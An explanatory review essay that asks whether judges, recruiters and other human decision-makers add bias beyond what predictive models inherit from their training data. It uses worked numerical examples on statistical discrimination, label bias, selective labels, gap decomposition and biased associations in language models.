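# Do human decision-makers add bias beyond what algorithms inherit from their training data?

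## How a person and a trained model judge the same case

Judges, lenders, recruiters and doctors all have to predict how things will turn out for other people, such as whether a defendant will offend again or a borrower will repay. Statistical models now make many of the same predictions, using patterns learned from records of past cases. If those records contain prejudice or error, a model can reproduce it, and a large literature on algorithmic fairness studies how that happens. The people these models advise or replace read much the same files, and it is a separate question whether they add much prejudice or error of their own to what the files already contain.

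### A shoplifting case

In an invented case, a court has convicted a 24-year-old woman of shoplifting and must choose between jail and probation. She has two earlier convictions. Her age and record are features, recorded facts about a case that a person or a model can use. Her sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* against confusing the legal category with the dataset column that represents it, which may be missing or inferred from something else.

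To build a model, someone collects the files of several thousand past offenders and notes for each whether police arrested them again within two years of release. That yes or no is the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The label only approximates what the court cares about, since many crimes never lead to an arrest. A fitting procedure then finds the weights on age and convictions that bring the predictions closest to the labels. Suppose the resulting formula is a constant of 0.4, minus 0.05 for each year of age, plus 0.2 for each conviction. The woman's total is 0.4 − 1.2 + 0.4 = −0.4, which the logistic function, a formula that turns any number into a probability, converts to 40%. If she were ten years older with the same record, her probability would be 29%. A man of 24 with two convictions also gets 40%, because the model has no input for sex.

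Real tools are often not much more elaborate. The Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American pretrial tool, uses nine factors, whose weights seem to come from this kind of regression, rounded to whole numbers, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts. COMPAS, a commercial rival, starts from 137 questions. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes its output as a score from 1 to 10, with 8 and above labelled high. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched the accuracy of COMPAS with only two features, age and prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

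A judge given the same file relies on her beliefs about what a second conviction indicates, rather than on a table of weights. Those beliefs come from her training and the cases she happens to remember. She also sees the defendant, which gives her private information, meaning facts the model lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. The defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness may also sway her, though they predict little or nothing about future crime. Prediction is only part of her job, and if she also weighs deterrence and retribution, she may jail a defendant she considers low risk.

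Courts record a judge's sentence but not the judge's estimate of risk, so researchers have to infer that estimate or run an experiment in which participants state theirs as a number. In the experiments behind *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, online participants read descriptions of 50 people, estimated each person's probability of rearrest, and earned larger bonuses for more accurate estimates.

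Suppose the model's predictions over a year of cases average 42% for men and 36% for women. That six-point difference is a group gap, the difference between the average judgements given to two groups. Since the model ignores sex, the gap must come from the men being younger or having longer records. Now suppose the judge's predictions on the same files average 45% for men and 33% for women, a gap of twelve points. Whether human decision-makers add bias then depends on whether their group gaps exceed the model's on the same cases and, if so, whether the excess is an error.

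The judge's extra six points are harder to explain. They might reflect something she saw in the courtroom, or a true difference between men and women that the model cannot use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that a tool which treats women like men may overpredict women's reoffending. Or the judge may hold false beliefs about women, or simply be lenient toward them. The twelve points alone are consistent with all of these explanations.

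"The same case" can mean two things. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, a survey of economic models, distinguishes two comparisons. The first is between people who look alike to the decision-maker, and tests whether group membership changes the judgement. The second is between people who would in fact behave the same way, and tests whether their average treatment differs. A judge can pass the first test and still fail the second. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, someone from there who will never offend again may have a longer record than an equally harmless person from elsewhere, and so get a higher risk estimate, even from a judge who treats identical files identically. Experimenters can make the first comparison by controlling what is in the file. The second requires outcomes that the judge cannot know in advance and that researchers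 often never see.

### Dislike, group averages and false beliefs

Economists classify unequal treatment by the decision-maker's motives and beliefs. Gary Becker's 1957 model describes taste-based discrimination, which means treating a group worse out of dislike, regardless of what one believes about its outcomes. A judge who thinks a man and a woman each pose a 40% risk, but jails men above 35% and women only above 45%, would be discriminating against men in this way.

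Statistical discrimination means using group membership to predict an individual's outcome, and it needs no dislike at all. Edmund Phelps worked it out in 1972 for an employer who sees an imperfect signal of a worker's productivity, such as a test score. In the version that Onuchic sets out, the employer's best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × group average

Here w is the variance of true productivity within the group, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the signal's error. If the signal is perfect, w equals 1 and the group average doesn't affect the estimate. The noisier the signal, the more the estimate depends on the group average.

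The same arithmetic applies loosely to the shoplifter. Suppose her file points to a risk of 40%, w is 0.7, and the true averages are 30% for women and 40% for men. The estimate for her is 37%, and the estimate for a man with an identical file is 40%. If the judge wrongly believes that men average 50%, the estimate for the man rises to 43%. The gap between the two estimates is then six points, and half of it comes from the false belief. Economists call this error inaccurate statistical discrimination.

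Under the formula, the average gap between groups can also be zero even when almost every matched pair is treated differently. Suppose both groups truly average 40%, but files contain less information about women, so w is 0.5 for them and 0.7 for men. If a file points to 60%, the estimate is 54% for a man and 50% for a woman. If it points to 20%, the estimate is 26% for a man and 30% for a woman. Over all cases, these differences cancel out and the two groups have the same average estimate.

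Accurate beliefs can also produce unfair outcomes. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, stress that perfectly rational prediction can do so without any intent to discriminate. In Kenneth Arrow's version of the theory, for example, employers who expect fewer skilled workers in one group read that group's test scores more sceptically. Its members then gain less from training, so fewer of them train, and the employers' expectation becomes accurate.

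Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) show in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that the same amount of unequal treatment can result from many different combinations of dislike for a group and false beliefs about it. They also reviewed nearly three decades of discrimination research in ten economics journals. About 62% of the papers discussed whether the discrimination was taste-based or statistical, but fewer than 7% included inaccurate beliefs in the analysis. A researcher who finds two equally productive groups treated unequally will tend to conclude that employers dislike one of them, when false beliefs would explain the data just as well. The cause also affects the remedy, since correct information can help an employer who is mistaken but may have no effect on one who is hostile.

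### Three things people call bias

Some of the disagreement over algorithms is about what "bias" means. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, complained that writers used the word sometimes as a description and sometimes as an accusation, and that this hurt the debate. People use it to mean at least three things: a difference between groups, a systematic error of prediction, and unfair treatment. The shoplifting court can produce any one of these without the other two.

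Suppose the model's average predictions are 42% for men and 36% for women, and police do go on to rearrest 42% of the men and 36% of the women. Suppose also that the predictions hold for every kind of record and that the records are sound. The averages then differ between the groups, but there is no systematic error, and everyone with the same file gets the same prediction. Few would call that unfair. Grazioso and colleagues give a medical parallel, in which clinicians have no reason to want equal rates of predicted illness for men and women when the illness is more common in one group. They add that under European Union law a statistical disparity is not necessarily discrimination, though it can shift the burden of proof to the accused party.

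The same model might be used in a county where men and women have similar records and reoffend equally often, but everyone's true risk is ten points lower than in the place that supplied the training data. It would then overstate every risk by ten points. Statisticians call this bias, meaning the gap between an estimate's expected value and the true value. The error is the same for both sexes, so nobody fares worse because of their sex, but it is still harmful if people go to jail because of it.

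A different judge could treat people unfairly while estimating every risk correctly and jailing the same share of women as of men. He jails the shoplifter because he thinks theft is unbecoming in a woman, and he spares another woman out of chivalry, though she should have gone to jail on the merits. Both decisions depend on the defendant's sex, but they offset each other in the overall jailing rate for women.

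Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, cover all these uses by defining bias as systematic deviation from some standard, so anyone who uses the word has to name the standard. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) defines bias more narrowly, as a direct causal effect of one variable on another that people consider unjustified. It defines a disparity as a direct or indirect effect that includes such a bias. By that definition, a gap that arises through criminal records would count as a disparity if, for example, prejudiced policing had lengthened the records.

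Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, distrust the neutral usage. They argue that if any deviation from any standard is bias, then bias can never disappear, and people who resist change can dismiss public demands to end it as naive. That seems a fair warning about public argument, but measurement is hard to do without the neutral sense. A researcher can find that the gap between groups is larger in a judge's decisions than in a benchmark (the prediction or standard the judge is compared with) well before anyone has settled whether the excess wrongs somebody.

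### From parole tallies to risk scores

Researchers compared human judgement with formulas long before machine learning. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 offenders on parole. Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also judged the offenders' prospects. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting success, were much worse at predicting failure, and left many cases undecided.

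The psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison famous with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. It covered about 20 such studies, and by his later count the formula did at least as well as the clinician in every one. By 1996 he and William Grove had counted 136 studies. The formula was more accurate in 64, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. On average, the formula was only about 10% more accurate, according to *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues.

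In most of those studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula had, and more. Such extra information is the usual defence of human judgement, but it seldom made the clinicians more accurate than the formula, though Grove and Meehl suspect it helped them match the formula in many of the studies that ended in a tie. These studies measured accuracy, however, rather than bias. A clinician who judges the same case differently on different days can be inaccurate without being biased against any group.

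Race moved to the centre of the argument in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Its best-known comparison is between Brisha Borden and Vernon Prater. Borden, who is Black, was 18 when she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter worth a total of $80. Prater, who is white, was 41 and already had convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery when he shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. COMPAS rated Borden high risk and Prater low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse break-in.

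Two cases prove little, but the totals showed the same pattern. Among people who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a higher-risk label, against 23.5% of white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Grazioso and colleagues explain that both sides could be right, because a tool that is equally predictive for two groups with different rearrest rates will generally have unequal error rates.

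Those figures compare the software's predictions with what later happened, not with the predictions of the judges who would otherwise decide alone. Angwin and colleagues themselves noted that for two centuries such decisions had rested with people "guided by their instincts and personal biases". Since no perfect predictor is available, a court must choose between a judge, a tool, and a judge who has seen the tool's score. The obvious next step was to have people and models assess the same defendants.

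### Where the question sits

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation helps distinguish three kinds of research. Y is the outcome, X the recorded features, U the facts that only the judge sees, and ε the distracting cues, such as demeanour and fatigue. The model's prediction is f(X), and the judge's is g(X, U, ε). The first kind of research measures validity, or how close f(X) comes to Y. The second compares f(X) with g(X, U, ε). The third examines how a judge's decisions change once she sees the model's prediction.

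Whether a tool predicts rearrest well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether it changes their decisions are separate questions. A tool can predict fairly well and still do no better than judges. It can also predict better than judges but have no effect because they ignore it. Similarly, showing that a model's errors fall unevenly on two groups does not establish whether a judge's errors fall even more unevenly.

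Testing whether people add bias means comparing the judge with the model. If the judge's gap between men and women is larger than the model's, the excess could come from g, U or ε. Her g may put too much weight on sex, or misread some other feature that differs between men and women. U may differ between the groups, in which case the larger gap could be well founded. The cues in ε will mostly scatter her judgements in both directions, and they widen the gap only if they work against one group more than the other, as when a judge takes the same manner for remorse in a woman and sullenness in a man. If the researcher sees sentences instead of the judge's estimates, the gap may also reflect her other aims in sentencing.

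This comparison uses f(X) as the benchmark for the judge, but f is fitted to labels that may themselves be biased. If police arrest men more readily than women for the same conduct, the labels contain that difference and so do the fitted weights. A judge whose gap between groups equals the model's would then add no bias beyond the model's, but she could still be as wrong as the model is.

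## What a model inherits from its training data, and what it does not

How much of a model's gap between groups is error depends on where its training data came from. Inherited bias is the part of the gap that comes from errors or past discrimination in that data. Past decisions may serve as the labels, distort what the labels measure, determine whose outcomes are recorded, or shape the features. These routes do not all bias the model in the same direction, and one of them can make it favour the people whom earlier decision-makers treated worst.

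### When the label is someone's decision

Suppose a firm trains a model to screen job applications, using its past shortlists as labels. Its recruiter shortlisted 50% of well-qualified men but, out of dislike, only 40% of equally qualified women. A model that includes sex as a feature will accurately predict these rates. The model inherits the entire ten-point gap, so comparing the recruiter with it would show the recruiter adding no bias. Removing sex from the features helps only if nothing else in the application, such as attendance at a women's college, reveals it.

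Labels of this kind are common in hiring software, according to *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020). They are also the norm in medical imaging. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers almost always train X-ray models on radiologists' diagnoses, because there is rarely an independent record of the patient's actual condition. Even a biopsy result is often a pathologist's opinion.

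Radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. Suppose fresh radiologists flag 90% of faint tumours, tired ones flag 70%, and each group read half the training scans. A model trained on their readings will then give a faint tumour about an 80% chance of being flagged, whatever the time of day. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that such a model automates all of the radiologists' biases, which seems slightly too strong. One of their own examples is a radiologist who has just read several clear scans and feels that a positive one is due. A scan contains no information about the scans before it, so errors like that should mostly average out. The same averaging removes much of the inconsistency in how people judge the same case. Prejudice against a group remains, because it correlates with something that can be inferred from the features.

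### When the label measures the wrong thing

Uneven policing makes arrests a biased label for crime. Suppose 40% of released offenders in each of two districts commit another crime. Police arrest three quarters of them in the heavily patrolled district and half of them in the other, so the recorded rearrest rates are 30% and 20%. A model that uses people's district as an input will reproduce those rates accurately, but the ten-point gap between the districts is entirely error if the court wants to predict crime.

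Health spending has a similar flaw as a measure of illness. Many large American health systems use a commercial risk score to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualify automatically, and doctors help decide about those from the 55th percentile up. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, compared the health of Black and white patients with the same value on one such score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with 26% more chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile, so the score understated their need relative to that of white patients. Correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those who get the extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

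The cause was the label the algorithm predicted, which was the cost of each patient's care. Access to care is unequal, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that White patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, so they run up larger bills. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the same problem, reports that the cost predictions were equally good for both groups. A developer who checked the model's accuracy against its own label would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the fault because they had a second measure of need, the patients' actual illnesses, but courts have no equivalent record of undetected crime.

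### When past decisions choose the sample

Police learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if they search that person, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. This is called the selective labels problem, in which an outcome is recorded only for people who received a certain decision. Rambachan and Roth proved that, under certain conditions, the more prejudiced police are against a group when choosing whom to search, the more a model trained on those searches favors that group.

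In the model, a police officer sees a pedestrian's recorded features, such as age and location, and also has private information, such as how the person is behaving. She uses both to estimate accurately the chance that the person is carrying contraband, and searches anyone above a threshold. She is a taste-based discriminator, so her threshold is lower for Black pedestrians. A data scientist then trains an algorithm, using data only from people who were searched, to predict whether a search finds contraband from recorded features that include race.

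Officers pick out people who behave suspiciously, so the people they search are riskier than their recorded features suggest. For any given set of recorded features, the model's prediction works out as

prediction = true average risk + average extra risk among those searched

where the extra risk is the part that only the officer could see. As officers become more biased against Black pedestrians, they search more of those who are behaving normally. The second term shrinks for Black pedestrians and stays the same for white ones. The model's predictions therefore become more favourable to Black pedestrians as the officers become more hostile to them. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

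Suppose that Black and white pedestrians with the same recorded features behave alike. A third seem calm and have a 5% chance of carrying contraband, a third seem nervous and have a 15% chance, and a third seem furtive and have a 40% chance. The true average is 20% in both groups. Officers search white pedestrians only if the risk is above 30%, so they search only those who seem furtive. The table shows what models trained on three different labels predict for Black pedestrians as officers lower the search threshold for that group. The top row also gives the predictions for white pedestrians, whose threshold stays at 30%.

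| Officers' threshold for Black pedestrians | Label: contraband found (searched people only) | Label: officer searched (everyone) | Label: contraband found, with unsearched people counted as clean (everyone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no bias) | 40% | 33% | 13% |
| 10% | 27.5% | 67% | 18% |
| 0% (search everyone) | 20% | 100% | 20% |

With the threshold at 10%, the model trained on search results rates Black pedestrians at 27.5% and white pedestrians at 40%. An automated rule that searched everyone rated above 30% would search all the white pedestrians with these features and none of the Black ones. If officers search every Black pedestrian, the model's figure for them is correct, but its figure for white pedestrians is twice the true rate.

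With the other two labels, the model inherits the officers' bias in the ordinary way. A model that predicts the officer's decision gives Black pedestrians higher scores the more biased the officers are. So does a model that treats everyone the officers left alone as innocent, a shortcut that Rambachan and Roth say is common in some medical work. In both cases the officers' bias changes the label, whereas in bias reversal it changes only who is in the sample.

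A model can also reverse a prejudice when that prejudice leads to fewer records. Suppose that Black and white applicants have identical CVs, and that in each group a third have a 20% chance of doing well in the job, a third 50% and a third 80%. Interviews reveal each applicant's chance. If a manager hires white applicants from 50% up but Black applicants only at 80%, the white employees will succeed 65% of the time and the Black employees 80%. A model trained on those employees will prefer Black applicants. It will overestimate both groups, whose true average is 50%, but it will overestimate Black applicants more.

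The result holds only if the decision-maker has private information. Otherwise, people with the same recorded features would all be equally risky, and lowering the threshold would not change the prediction. The label must also be accurate, so the result fails if officers plant evidence on Black pedestrians or overlook it on white ones. It applies most clearly to models that use the protected attribute as an input. In models without it, the effect can favor either group. If the extra searches mostly reach Black pedestrians whose other features are more typical of white ones, the lower predictions will mainly benefit white pedestrians. Where reversal holds, the model treats the group facing bias better than it would have if the officers had been unbiased, but that does not make the model fair.

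To illustrate the theory, Rambachan and Roth used New York City's stop-and-frisk records for 2008 to 2013, which cover over 4 million stops and more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as private information and hid it from the model. Then they deleted selected searches from the data to imitate officers with different degrees of bias. As the simulated bias grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk, while the models trained on the other two labels placed more there. The exercise confirms that the mechanism works in realistic data, but it does not show how biased New York's officers were, because the starting data contained only people they had chosen to search.

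### Unequal records for people who behave alike

A model can also inherit bias through its features, as when uneven policing has lengthened some people's criminal records. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, call a model discriminatory if its average predictions differ between groups of defendants who would behave the same. In a linear model, each feature contributes

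weight on the feature × group difference in the feature among people who would behave the same

and the total discrimination is the sum of these products. Suppose each earlier conviction adds 5 points to the predicted risk, and Black defendants average 0.4 more convictions than white defendants who would behave the same. Convictions then add 2 points of discrimination, even if the model is group-blind.

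Arnold and colleagues prefer to correct the feature by subtracting the difference before fitting the model. In the example, they would subtract 0.4 convictions from every Black defendant's count. To know how much to subtract, they need to know how all defendants would behave if released, but courts learn this only about those whom judges release. New York assigns cases to bail judges almost at random, and some judges release at least 85% of defendants. Arnold and colleagues used the differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate how defendants would behave if a judge released everyone.

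They applied this to New York City's arraignments from late 2008 to late 2013, predicting pretrial misconduct, defined as a missed court date or a new arrest. An ordinary model with 12 features, none of them race, gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than it gave white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Nearly every feature contributed to this gap. Correcting for the detained defendants' missing outcomes cut the model's mean squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the discrimination. Adjusting the features then removed the discrimination and raised the error only slightly, leaving it 12.1% below the ordinary model's. In New York, then, unequal records mattered much more for the group gap than sample selection did.

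Police influence who gets arrested again, so this outcome could be biased, but the results were similar when Arnold and colleagues counted only missed court dates. A harder objection is that the adjusted model gives different scores to defendants whose files are identical except for race. Many people would call that discrimination, and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that it may be open to legal challenge.

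### When a model is more biased than its users intend

People who do not want to favour their own group may still act in ways that train a model to favour it. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) start from the psychological finding that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones. Recommendation systems learn from clicks, and people often click without much thought. In the paper's theory, users find a post less appealing at the moment of choice if it comes from someone in another group, and this effect is stronger when they are in a hurry. A system that ranks posts by expected clicks will therefore rank other groups' posts lower than the user would on reflection.

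Ranking can make the gap larger still. Suppose users click on posts from their own group 1 percentage point more often on average. Within each group, click rates vary with features that the system records (a standard deviation of about 1 point) and with qualities that it doesn't record, such as wit (about 5 points). If one picks a post from each group at random, the own-group post will have the higher click rate about 56% of the time. But the system will rank it higher about 76% of the time, because its predictions don't reflect the unrecorded qualities and so vary much less than the actual click rates.

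Agan and colleagues tested the theory by asking online participants to choose four films from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation carried a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. One group had five minutes to choose, with a clock counting down in milliseconds, and the other had fifteen minutes. Among the 981 participants, who roughly matched the racial make-up of the United States, those in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. The difference was 1.4 points for those with more time, and was only marginally significant. A model trained on the hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, compared with about 1 place for a model trained on the unhurried choices.

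A second experiment, with 753 white men, is less convincing. The men's preference for their own group was 0.5 points under pressure and 0.8 points without it, neither statistically significant. The models still ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 and 1.9 places higher. Agan and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can expose a bias too small to detect in the raw choices. The models may instead have fitted chance patterns in a small sample and turned them into a consistent ranking. That ranking would still be bad for the people placed lower, but the bias would not have come from the users. In a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) planned a repeat with about 3,200 white men, including a version with only one minute to choose.

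The same team then examined Facebook. Interviewers had 662 American users share their screens and recorded the first 60 posts in each user's News Feed. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person. Among posts that users rated equally, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher than those by other friends. The ratings showed no significant preference for the user's own group. For People You May Know, which suggests new friends, the team found no detectable difference among 436 users and could rule out an own-group advantage larger than 0.187 places. The results were similar among 200 users in India, where the groups were Hindus and Muslims. Posts from a user's own religion ranked 1.11 places higher, and friend suggestions again showed no detectable difference, though that estimate was much less precise.

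In a separate survey, people said they think harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, which fits the theory. But the two Facebook systems differ in many other ways, and the researchers had no access to the code. They also had users rate posts by how much they wanted to see them, but suggested friends by familiarity. If people know more members of their own group, adjusting for familiarity could hide some of the bias in friend suggestions. The News Feed result doesn't have this weakness, so it is better evidence that a model's gap between groups can exceed the gap in what its users say they want.

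### Biases that language models form on their own

Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which contains many biases they can inherit. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that models can pass explicit tests of social bias and still make biased associations, much as people who sincerely believe in equality can.

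Training models on machine-written text can widen gaps between groups. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports what happens to language models over successive rounds of such training. For each profession, it compares how often the model correctly recognises members from different groups. For nurses, the difference between groups grew from about 9 points after training on human data to 32 points three rounds later. For attorneys, it rose from 20.5 to 43.8 points in two rounds, then fell almost to zero by the fifth. That fall isn't necessarily an improvement, since the difference would also disappear if the model stopped recognising attorneys from any group.

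A task with a known correct answer makes it easier to test whether models also form biases that their data cannot explain. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025) uses a hiring game in which four invented peoples, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, apply for jobs in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, the player sees a vacancy, chooses an applicant from one of the four groups, and learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the players don't know that. The researchers measured how far players sorted groups into different types of work, on a scale from 0 for an even spread to 2 for complete segregation. Random hiring scores 0.25, because chance alone produces some unevenness. Human players scored 0.84, and leading models of the time averaged 1.39. Newer and larger models generally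 segregated more than their predecessors.

Which group ended up in which job varied from one run to the next, about as much for the models as for people. If the models had inherited a prejudice about the Tufa from their training data, the same pattern should have recurred across runs. Early luck is a better explanation. When a Tufa doctor succeeds, the model sends the next Tufa applicant to a similar job, so it gets no evidence that a Weki would have done equally well. The tendency to repeat what worked may well come from training, but the resulting bias against a particular group doesn't.

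In this game the habit does not hurt the player's results, because every choice is equally good. When Wu and colleagues cut the chance of success to 10%, most models tried more options and segregated less, although segregation fell below the level of random hiring in only two set-ups. General appeals to fairness had mixed effects. A bonus for hiring a variety of people for each type of job worked much better, and brought segregation below the random level in almost every model. The bias is therefore partly a product of the goal, since the original instructions rewarded only successful hires.

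Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, built a task in which they knew exactly how much each feature should count. Four language models chose which of two simulated patients should get priority. Some features predicted a patient's risk, while others differed between two hidden groups and, in the basic version of the task, predicted nothing. The models received 80 labelled examples, and Wu and Xiao fitted a simple regression to the same 80. When they changed a patient's group-linked features to the values the patient would have had in the other group, the regression's choices did not, on average, shift toward or away from that patient, but the language models' chance of choosing the patient moved by 21 to 29 percentage points.

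When Wu and Xiao made the features more predictive, the regression's reliance on them rose from zero to 23 points, but the language models' reliance barely changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reliance was 24 points when the features were worthless and 21 points when the regression's was 23, so a test of only the second case would have made it look well calibrated.

Part of the explanation seems to be that the models treat a higher number as a sign of greater need. Qwen3.7-max's choices moved by 26.8 points when Wu and Xiao showed the worthless features as levels 1 to 4, but by 10.1 points when they showed the same categories as arbitrary two-letter codes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the shift fell from 8.6 points to about zero. In the simulation, one group tended to have higher values, so reading numbers this way was enough to create a group gap without any belief about the group.

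In real hospital records, the group-linked features were unordered categories such as the patient's insurer, and switching them moved Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points on average. Wu and Xiao also tested a scoring rule under which being on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, did raise a patient's priority. Under that rule, changing the insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid should have moved Sonnet's choices by 10.4 points, but it moved them by 40.3.

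## Measuring what people add relative to a benchmark

Wu and Xiao could measure exactly how far a language model's choices were from correct because they had written the rule for a correct choice. Nobody has such a rule for judging job applicants or defendants, so researchers compare people's judgements with a benchmark, usually a formula fitted to past outcomes. They disagree mostly about which benchmark to use.

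### Splitting the gap

Imagine a recruiter who predicts how well job applicants will perform, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each file gives the applicant's years of experience, X, and sex, where G is 1 for women and 0 for men. To keep things simple, suppose the firm hires everyone and supervisors rate their work a year later. A regression on those ratings gives the benchmark:

benchmark = α + βX + γG

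A second regression, on the recruiter's predictions for the same people, gives the weights that best describe her judgement:

recruiter = a + bX + cG

Let D be women's average experience minus men's. Averaging each equation over the women and over the men, and then subtracting, removes the constants. The benchmark's group gap is βD + γ and the recruiter's is bD + c. The difference between the two is the added gap:

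added gap = (c − γ) + (b − β)D

The first term is the extra weight she puts on sex. The second is her misuse of experience, which affects the gap only if women and men differ in average experience. Her inconsistency does not change the gap if it affects both sexes equally.

Suppose a year of experience is worth 4 points in the benchmark and 3 points to the recruiter. A woman scores 1 point lower than a man with equal experience in the benchmark, and 5 points lower with the recruiter. Women have one year less experience than men on average. In symbols, β = 4, γ = −1, b = 3, c = −5 and D = −1. The benchmark's gap is 4 × (−1) − 1 = −5 points, and the recruiter's is 3 × (−1) − 5 = −8. The added gap is −3, of which −4 comes from sex and +1 from experience. The experience term is positive because the recruiter undervalues experience, and women have less of it.

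The two terms can offset each other. If she ignored experience, the second term would be +4 and the added gap would be zero, even though she would still mark women down by 4 points more than the benchmark does at every level of experience.

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) measures disparity as the difference in judgement between groups with the same features, which in this example is c alone. The paper's experiment shows why the other term matters. Participants had an incentive to estimate people's maths test scores accurately from their age, sex and education. When their only help was an average that pooled men and women, they predicted lower scores for women, although the women had done better. In the preliminary analysis, this seemed to happen because participants misunderstood how the link between education and maths scores differs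 between the sexes, not because they marked a woman below a man with a similar profile.

The formula above cannot capture such differences because it assumes the recruiter values a year of experience equally in women and men. Suppose instead she gives men 5 points per year of experience and women 3, plus a flat 7 points for women, and men average six years and women five. Her gap is still −8. But she rates a woman with six years' experience 5 points below a man with the same experience, and a woman with five years' experience only 3 points below. Measured at men's average experience, her extra weight on sex is −4, and her use of experience helps women by 1 point. Measured at women's average, the extra weight is −2, and her use of experience hurts them by 1 point.

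Economists know this problem from the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, their standard tool for splitting group gaps into components. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, tested how often the choice of reference group reverses a conclusion. They split the difference in death rates between men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one dataset. With linear regression, at least one component changed sign in 27 subsets when the reference group was switched, but the reversal was significant at the 5% level in only 2. With TabPFN, a pretrained transformer, there were reversals in 76 subsets, 19 of them significant. In one subset, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. The patients' condition on arrival explained 2.1 points of this gap with women as the reference group, and −0.7 points with men. Quintero and colleagues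 advise reporting both versions, which seems right for the recruiter too.

### If the label is wrong

Suppose the supervisors understate women's performance by 2 points. The true gap is then −3, and the recruiter's −8 consists of −3 explained by performance, −2 inherited from the label and −3 added by the recruiter.

This treats the recruiter as if she had learned from the supervisors' ratings, as the model did. She may have, if she has spent years seeing which of her hires were rated well. But if she has never seen the ratings, she inherited nothing from them, and all 5 points by which her gap exceeds the true one are her own error. Correcting the label raises γ from −1 to +1, because women now do slightly better than men with equal experience. Her excess weight on sex becomes −6, and experience still contributes +1. The original −3 is still the distance between her and the model, but in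 that case it understates her own error.

A faulty label can also make an unbiased recruiter look biased. A recruiter whose gap was −3 would be right about women on average, but her added gap would be +2, so a researcher who trusted the ratings would conclude that she favoured women.

### When more weight on the group is rational

A forecaster can put more weight on sex than the benchmark does without making a mistake. In Phelps's formula, she puts weight w on what she knows about the individual and 1 − w on the group average. If what she knows about two people is identical but their group averages differ by 10 points, her estimates for them differ by 2 points when w is 0.8 and by 5 points when w is 0.5. She reasons correctly from the same facts about the groups in both cases, but she knows less about the individuals in the second.

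Now suppose the recruiter has to infer experience from vague CVs, and rightly gives them a weight of 0.75. Each year of experience that a CV suggests then adds 0.75 × 4 = 3 points. The remaining 0.25 goes to the average experience for the applicant's sex, which is a year lower for women and so lowers their scores by 0.25 × 4 = 1 point. Adding the benchmark's −1 makes her weight on sex −2. A rational recruiter with poor information would therefore have b = 3 and c = −2. She puts twice as much weight on sex as the benchmark does, but her gap is 3 × (−1) − 2 = −5, the same as the benchmark's.

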